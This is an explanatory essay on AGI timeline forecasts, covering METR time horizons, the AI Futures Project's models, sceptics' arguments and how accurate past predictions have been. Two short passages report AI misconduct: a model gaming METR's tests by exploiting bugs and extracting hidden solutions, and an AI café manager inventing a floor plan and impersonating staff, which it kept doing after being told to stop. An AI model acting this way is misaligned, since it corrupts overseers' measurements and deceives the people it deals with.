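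Small gains in reliability can produce large gains in the length of task an agent can finish. Todd's example was booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it completes them 82% of the time. The same arithmetic suggests why horizons might double regularly. With a 1% error rate, an agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake. With half that error rate it gets through 138. Steadily halving the error rate would therefore steadily double the horizon. (Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so this is only a rough model.)

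Todd extended these trends and projected that by 2028 AI could complete projects that take several weeks. He didn't think spending and computing power could keep growing as fast much beyond 2030, so he expected either AGI by about then or a marked slowdown. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that all four sources have kept working so far, and that several of his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low.

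### How the AI Futures Project dates the automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses a more concrete target, an automated coder. AI meets this target if the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecasters first choose the 80% time horizon that such a system would need. They then estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to reach that horizon, and use a model to project when a company will have that much. Because they're unsure of each input, they use a range of values and get a range of dates.

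Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) show in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* how much a forecast depends on its inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

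A simplified version of the calculation separates the effects of the two changes. Starting from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, three working years are 12 doublings away and one working year is 10.4. At 5.5 months each, 12 doublings take 66 months. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts this by 18 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one then cuts it by only another six, because it removes just 1.6 doublings.

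Even with both changes, the simple formula gives 42 months from April 2026, or autumn 2029, over a year later than Kokotajlo's median. His model gets an earlier date largely by letting the doubling speed up. One reason to expect this is that someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so an AI that fully matched people might have no limit on its horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doubling may have to speed up at some point before AGI, but nobody knows when.

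Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call these "huge weaknesses" of the method. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend. In August they therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Uplift starts at 1, meaning no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

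months needed = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These figures give 5 × log2(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The weak point is the estimate of the present uplift. A METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at 4 times, on average. The formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

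The August forecasts combined methods based on the time horizon, uplift and company revenue, which gave similar dates. The median dates for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. The agreement between the methods is mildly reassuring, but the same three people chose the inputs for all of them. Sarma and colleagues complain that influential forecasting models like this one lack independent validation.

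The group also checks its forecasts by comparing measurable progress with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would mean the automated coder arrives in 2028. By August, the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%.

Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's capabilities index since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This figure underlies METR's November report on Anthropic, which prompted the move to 2027. If five index points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months, and the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working year in 15 months.

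Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give 2027 as the date for an AI researcher that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This date applies only if companies don't deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

METR's finding went against the AI Futures Project's decision in December 2025 to postpone its forecast. *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved the forecast back by three to five years, in significant part because the group had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated. But the evidence for reversing the postponement is weak. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's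 acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

### A 50% success rate is a low bar

Most jobs require people to succeed at more than half of their assignments. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, both measured on the old tasks.

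The usual reply is that both horizons are growing at about the same rate. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. A stricter standard therefore delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. A fivefold gap adds 2.3 doublings, or nine months if the horizon doubles every four months and 16 months if it doubles every seven.

Much work needs more than 80% reliability, though. METR can't yet measure a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, including very short ones. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the same curve holds up to 99%, its 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that would be under five minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 16 hours would take nearly eight more doublings, or about two and a half years even at the fast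 pace.

Letting an AI retry a task often doesn't help. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Retrying could help only with the remaining third, and only if someone could tell which attempts had succeeded.

### Too few long tasks, and models that cheat

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its tests include tasks that the model fails. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those. According to The Decoder, five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. Lee notes that, as a result, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at the fast pace. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

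Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's score. If the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon will be overestimated, but the slope of the line will hardly change. This argument holds for the years up to 2025 but is weaker for the newest models, because most of the tasks are now too easy for them. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore be partly noise.

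Cheating makes the newest scores even harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test software and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated those attempts, and METR considers none of them reliable. METR thinks the model isn't far ahead of its rivals, so the 270-hour figure shouldn't count as evidence that AI can already do month-long projects. METR checks suspicious attempts by hand, but this gets harder as models get better at hiding what they did.

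### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real assignments often depend on other people, change halfway through, or end in disagreement about whether the result is good. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, but that success rates had improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. The trends were similarly exponential, though the time horizons differed greatly between areas.

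If messiness only shortens the horizon by a constant factor, it adds another fixed delay. Naam's figures from inside the companies suggest that the factor is large. At an 80% success rate, AI handles real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

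Some of this gap exists because METR timed people who were new to the work. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task rated at three hours in METR's tests might therefore take an insider 10 to 40 minutes, even if the AI does as well on the insider's work as on the tests.

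Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing. If real-work horizons double more slowly than test horizons, the delay gets longer every year. His evidence covers only June to October at one company, which also changed its method between its two reports, so it doesn't yet establish a slower trend. But the doubling time greatly affects the forecast. Going from OpenAI's 16 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings. That would take a little over four years if each doubling took four months, seven and a half years if each took seven months, and almost thirteen years if each took twelve months.

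## Why do others expect it to take ten to twenty years?

People who expect AGI in ten to twenty years usually accept that AI will keep improving. But they think today's models lack abilities that more of the same training won't supply, or that the chips, electricity and money behind recent progress will run short before AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours notes that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two longtime sceptics, used to think an AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all, but now say it is about ten years away.

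### Learning on the job

A language model stops learning when its developer finishes training it. It can still use the text in front of it during a task, including its own notes, but the numbers that make up the model no longer change. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy compares what a model keeps from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in front of it to working memory. A new employee gets better at a job for months, while a model soon stops improving. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

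In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) illustrates the importance of learning on the job with a conversation he heard at a dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that he could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every worker does a hundred such tasks a day. A person learns each task from a little feedback, but nobody would pay for a separate training run for each one.

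Patel also notes that AI companies buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He thinks this would be largely pointless if models were about to learn as people do. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares paying experts for worked examples to building the expert systems of the 1980s. But this spending is weak evidence about anything more than a year or two away, because a company that expected human-like learning in 2029 would still want to sell a model that can use Excel in 2026.

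When he wrote the essay, Patel guessed that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. Karpathy gave fewer reasons for his estimate that useful agents would take a decade. When Patel asked why not one year or fifty, Karpathy said "it just feels like a decade to me" and described this as an intuition from about 15 years in the field.

Developers had used more data and computing power, and the new coding agents that impressed Karpathy so much in December 2025 made fewer mistakes at each step. Continual learning doesn't explain the improvement. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin says he could find no progress on it at all. The events of 2026 therefore contradict the claim that agents can't do substantial work until they learn on the job. It's still unclear whether they can take over whole jobs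 without continual learning.

A reader commenting under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that AI could speed up research on continual learning. If continual learning is five to fifteen years away at the present pace, and AI makes research five times as fast, the wait shrinks to one to three years. Patel finds it implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. His objection isn't decisive, because human researchers could supply the insight while AI writes the code and analyses the experiments.

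The other way is to pool the experience of many copies. Suppose a person learns a job in 100 days and an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience, or 100,000 days. Ten thousand copies working at once would collect that in ten days. This works only when there are thousands of similar jobs to practise on. The reader concedes that AI couldn't learn to win wars this way, and one laboratory's peculiar slides are a smaller case of the same problem. A single agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person wouldn't be much help there either because, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out, its employer would have to demonstrate a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five to ten.

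### From checkable problems to messy ones

AI has improved fastest where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped training on such problems would also make models better at work that is hard to check. They had a precedent in training models to follow instructions, which had helped with almost everything users asked for.

This time the skills mostly failed to transfer. By late 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, models were much better at mathematics and logic, but they still couldn't book a flight or organise a successful event on their own. A senior employee at an AI company said this had lengthened his own timeline, because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress. Agents improved that winter, but 80,000 Hours attributes this to training specifically on that kind of work, so it isn't evidence that skills transfer.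 If each kind of work needs its own training, the hardest to automate will be work whose results take months to appear, such as setting a company's strategy.

Wiblin collected results from tests that range from tidy assignments to real businesses:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders prefer the human's work to that of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, less than 5% of the time |
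| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier; a good human player could make over $60,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | The best model completes everything in about 3% of tasks |
| San Francisco shop | Manage a real shop | The bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
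| Stockholm café | Manage a real café | The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

Scores fall steeply from the top of the table to the bottom, but some of them are less informative than they look. The GDPval graders were themselves AI systems, and a human panel might be less generous. A model that scores 3% on AA-Briefcase may still be doing decent work, because a task counts only if the model gets everything right. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would complete 36% of tasks, so a score like this can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

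Andon Labs owns the two businesses and put AI in charge of nearly everything, including hiring. The café's AI manager got an electricity supplier and applied for permission to seat customers outdoors, but it made up the floor plan in the application. It ordered 120 eggs, though the café can't cook them. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence and, when told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone don't prove much. The shop's manager handled daily operations fairly well but hardly thought about long-term strategy, a weakness the transfer argument predicts.

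AI is clearly getting better at messy work. Wiblin describes the change as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". But we have no common scale for comparing progress on messy and tidy tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap is closing. This objection has held up better in 2026 than any other claim about what AI can't do.

### Why AI isn't more useful already

In December 2025 Patel observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. He dismisses as "cope" the common explanation that firms take years to adopt any new technology. He borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doubts that language models can become true continual learners. Skilled immigrants find work in a new economy without waiting decades for it to adapt, and an AI that was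 really like a person should fit in even faster. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy could hire more without risking a bad recruit.

Patel's comparison leaves out some of what makes employers cautious. Another reader of his essay points out that people learning a subject make familiar mistakes that a teacher can prepare for, while the same AI can go wrong at a different place each time. An employer who holds back for this reason is slow to adopt AI only because the AI lacks an ability that human recruits have. The shop and the café are better evidence for Patel. Andon Labs was eager to hand over control, so slow adoption can't explain why the AI managers struggled.

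AI revenue has grown much faster than Patel expected. At the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together bringing in about $30 billion a year, nearly twice what a group of fairly optimistic forecasters had predicted. By May 2026 Anthropic alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year. Wiblin reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to pass $200 billion between them by the end of the year. Patel had expected the industry to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, along with significant progress on continual learning. The revenue is arriving about three years early, without that progress.

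Revenue from AI shows that customers expect to benefit from it, but not that their profits have risen or that AI progress has sped up. 80,000 Hours suggests that models may have improved steadily until they became worth using at work, and that many firms then started using them at the same time.

Patel argues that if models had reached human level, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. This assumes that AI would sell for close to a human wage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the best models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. If AI companies automated work that now costs $10 trillion in wages and charged 3% of that, they would earn only $300 billion. Revenue in the hundreds of billions could therefore come from a little automation or a lot,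 and Patel's test could miss AGI if competition kept prices low.

### Chips, electricity and money near 2030

AI has grown partly by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. 80,000 Hours argues that this can't continue much beyond 2032, because AI would by then be using a huge share of all three. Training a single model might also cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion by that time. Few investors would pay that unless AI was clearly about to replace human labour on a massive scale.

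Epoch AI has estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. After that, growth would depend mostly on building more chip factories and better chips. Wiblin says that the supply of computing power has been tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. A tenfold increase takes about two years at the first rate and nearly thirteen at the second. Improving chip designs would make the real slowdown milder, but growth would still fall far short of the present pace.

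The limits on inputs imply that AGI's chance of arriving in any one year is highest before about 2032 and drops afterwards, but they don't point to any particular late date. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are among the shortest, has remarked that progress will taper off if AI hasn't transformed the world by about 2032. Such a slowdown helps explain how his spring forecast could have a median of 2030 and still leave a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2050.

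So far in 2026, the shortage of money has eased but the shortage of chips has worsened. Wiblin estimates that the industry will invest about $600 billion this year, and that the new data centres would need to bring in about that much every year to pay for themselves. Revenue of $200 billion makes that less far-fetched than it was. But the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, has risen by 50% since December 2025, even though much better chips are now on sale.

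### What longer thinking and reinforcement learning cost

Toby Ord thinks that some recent progress came from increases in computing power that companies can't repeat. Models released before late 2024 answered almost at once, while the reasoning models that followed could work through a problem first. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two thirds of their improvement came from extra thinking time and less than a third from better reasoning. Companies could go from no thinking time to a minute of it, but the world doesn't have enough chips for models to think for 10 or 100 minutes about every ordinary question.

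Reinforcement learning has a different drawback. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning about a hard problem and learn only whether its final answer was right, not which page contained the mistake or the breakthrough.

Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much this matters. Giving a model 100 times as long to think typically raised its score on a test from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much of it, which is four factors of ten instead of two. Each of the early GPT generations used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, and researchers had estimated that thinking time would have to grow about 1,000-fold to match such a step. If reinforcement learning again needs twice as many factors of ten, it would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold.

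At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply because they had done so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as the earlier stage of training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of the earlier stage. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by five and a half, from 2 to 11.

Epoch AI replied that Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning was thin and came from early models. It also objected that he had looked at what the best models cost on release, even though the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a difficult reasoning test. A year later it got the same result for $11 per question.

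Redwood Research adds that the 3% cost ratio hasn't risen as models have taken on longer tasks. This figure covers only successful attempts, so with a 50% success rate the true ratio may be nearer 6%, plus the cost of someone's time to check the work, which is still cheap. In January 80,000 Hours reported that some agents cost as much per hour as a human software engineer, but this was true only in extreme cases.

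Several AI researchers also objected that Ord's comparison leaves out the main benefit of reinforcement learning. Older models almost never completed programming tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long the models spent thinking. With reinforcement learning, newer models often complete tasks that take people hours.

80,000 Hours had cited Ord's analysis as a reason to expect slower progress in 2026, but didn't have much confidence in that prediction because companies had always found something new to scale up when the old method stopped producing gains. The slowdown didn't come, and Wiblin attributes much of the improvement in agents to reinforcement learning. The claim that reinforcement learning could produce little further improvement now looks wrong, or at least premature. Ord forecast a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards, so his prediction hasn't been proved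 wrong yet.

### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Many AI researchers doubt that more computing power will turn present methods into AGI. The usual evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the survey as part of a project by a panel of 24 researchers, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part in the survey, 67% of them from universities.

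The 76% may not refer to all 475 respondents. AAAI (2025) let people choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose the one on robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar share chose the section on AGI, about 150 people answered it, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest. The question also wasn't about when AGI would arrive. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2032 if they thought a better method was coming soon.

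The panel wrote that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. The objection about planning is weaker now, because by the end of 2025 programmers were getting whole computer games and apps from 10 or 20 hours of unsupervised work by Claude. The shop shows that the planning objection still partly holds, and the one about continuous learning hasn't weakened.

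Some sceptics also say that language models can only remix what people have written. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. The model wasn't specialised in mathematics and used no mathematical software. All the ingredients of the proof were already in the published literature, so this may have been remixing, but it still produced new mathematics. One technique came from another branch of mathematics, and few people working on the problem would have known it.

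### How long a new paradigm would take

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI might not be far away even if it needs a new paradigm. By his account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but won't be a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore considers an advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design on which language models run, and one as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

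He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If a paradigm has lasted t years,

chance that the next one takes more than x further years = t ÷ (t + x)

The formula comes from assuming that the present is a random moment in the paradigm's life. If that life lasts T years, the fraction already over, t ÷ T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than x years when T is greater than t + x, which means the fraction already over is less than t ÷ (t + x). The chance of that is also t ÷ (t + x), because all values of the fraction are equally likely.

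The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, and modern deep learning was sixteen.

| Chance that the new paradigm has arrived | Wait | As big as the transformer (t = 9) | As big as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | t ÷ 3 | 3 years | about 5 years |
| 50% | t | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 3t | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 9t | 81 years | 144 years |

The medians fall in 2035 and 2042, about when people with long timelines already expect AGI. Alexander is concerned with the top row. By this rule, even someone who is sure that language models are a dead end should accept a 25% chance that something will replace them by 2029 or 2031, which is far too high to ignore.

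The result depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network from 1967, and the step-by-step reasoning that models learned in 2024. Because 59 years have passed since the multi-layer perceptron, Lindy's law gives a 25% chance of another advance that big within twenty years. For an advance as big as step-by-step reasoning, it gives a 25% chance within eight months. Lindy's law doesn't show how big an advance AGI needs, which is what LeCun, Marcus and their critics are arguing about.

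The shape of the distribution matters less for Alexander's purpose, because it changes the long tail of the forecast but has little effect on the early part. If advances as big as the transformer instead arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%, close to his figure. The median wait would fall from nine years to about six, and the chance of waiting more than 27 years would fall from 25% to 5%.

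Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented rate and AI will increasingly help them. But he also says that the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving, in which case a full-scale search for one may not begin until that improvement stalls. He expects the search to take only a few months, as the companies try ideas they already have. By his own dates, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Computers were far too slow for most of that time and no longer are, but the example shows that a good idea can exist for decades before anyone makes it work.

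A new paradigm might also be the wrong one. If only half of advances as big as the transformer would be enough for AGI, the 25% chance within three years drops to about 13%.

Even the right new paradigm might not work well immediately. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander says that most of this time went into scaling up, which a company could now skip by using its existing data centres. Patel still expects continual learning to improve gradually, and compares it to a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. If a new paradigm as big as the transformer also needed five years to mature, Alexander's 25% date would move from 2029 to 2034, and his median from 2035 to 2040.

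## How accurate have past forecasts been?

The best-known predictions of the 1950s and 1960s put the arrival of human-level AI much too early. Since about 2022, most forecasters have instead expected slower progress than actually occurred. These recent errors are a reason to move forecasts that put AGI far off a few years earlier, but most of the errors concern test scores and revenue, which may be a poor guide to AGI.

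### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would pass for human in 30% of conversations. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do people's work by 1985. These famous claims give a lopsided picture of what people believed. In a rarely quoted 1972 poll, Donald Michie surveyed people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most gave the sensible answer that something like human-level AI would take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

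*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to measure how accurate past AI forecasts have been. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

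Armstrong and Sotala also used their data to test two old jokes about the field. The data contradict the first, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The second joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, fared better. Of the predictions labelled as expert, 21 of 62 named a year 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs and from those that had already failed.

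The half of this about amateurs rests on a spreadsheet mistake, which Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains. The database didn't record who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, and Armstrong and Sotala apparently took this for a list of experts. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, therefore counted as experts in some rows and amateurs in others. Both authors accept the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

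| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who worked on AGI expected it soonest. This could be because they knew more or because optimists choose that work, and the table can't show which group was right.

The tendency to predict AGI about twenty years away is weaker after the correction but still present, and it is less damning than it sounds. Someone who thinks AGI depends on a discovery that is equally likely to come in any year should give the same number of years whenever she is asked. Also, by 2012, only predictions for earlier years could have failed. A prediction of 2060 can't be shown to be too early until 2060, so a list of AGI dates that have expired will always make forecasters look too optimistic.

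### Four surveys of researchers

Katja Grace's surveys make it possible to follow the same question over eight years.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date hardly moved in six years, then moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years. ChatGPT came out between the second survey and the third. The year for a 10% chance moved much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts it at 2027, two years earlier than in the 2022 round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a different team's 2019 survey of researchers also gave 2060. Respondents who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined forecast later, from 2062 to 2076, though there were too few of them for this to mean much.

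Nobody can grade these dates yet, but Grace also asked about 32 smaller milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 respondents did well. They were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one result fell outside their 90% range, because AI still couldn't beat the best human players at Angry Birds. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

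The 2022 respondents, who answered the same questions, made very poor forecasts. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they predicted, eight of them outside their 90% range, and none arrived later. They predicted that AI would play poker at the level of a World Series champion in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, when the respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. The tasks they expected AI to master first were only slightly more likely to be mastered first, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

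Alexander suspects that similar respondents did much worse in 2022 than in 2016 because many of them pick a distance that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. If they always say "about six years", their forecasts will look very accurate in 2016 and poor in 2022. His figures partly support this. The median milestone's predicted date moved by three years between the surveys, halfway between the zero years expected if respondents had stuck to one date and the six expected if they had stuck to one distance.

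The biggest revisions were in mathematics, where respondents moved their forecasts earlier. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. If the mathematical results OpenAI has announced this autumn hold up, even 2037 was about a decade too late.

### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive have been unsteady, even though the forecasters have a track record to protect and revise their answers far more often than survey respondents can. On the easier of the site's two main questions, the forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason Alexander could find, and in April 2022 it dropped below its earlier low.

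PaLM, a Google language model, apparently triggered the 2022 change in the forecast. It used much the same method as GPT-3 with more computing power, and it improved about as much as published trends implied. ChatGPT and GPT-4 shocked the public but hardly moved the forecast. One user complained that the other users had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand".

The median forecast for the stricter question also moved much closer, from 50 years away in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, to July 2031 by the start of 2025.

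Metaculus does better on questions that resolve quickly. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared its forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with those of a simple formula based only on how often something has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 points on AI. Its forecasts are therefore informative about AI, but their advantage there is only about 70% as large as it is overall.

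Forecasts based on explicit models can also change substantially. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra modeled when a company could afford enough computing power to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and her median estimate was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because GPT-3 and its successors had impressed her and partly because she had overestimated the price of computing.

### Eighteen months of being too slow

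In October 2026 Todd compared various groups' forecasts since early 2025 with what happened. Several of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
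| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers (December 2024): about 2054 | Probably September 2026 |

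Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's, but the actual results were still much higher. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. An AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems (the last row), but mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution. Todd had given a 7% chance that an AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

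He blames his own errors on two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He also misread how test scores grow. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, an equally large step later on takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%. (The doubling has to stop somewhere, because no score can pass 100%.)

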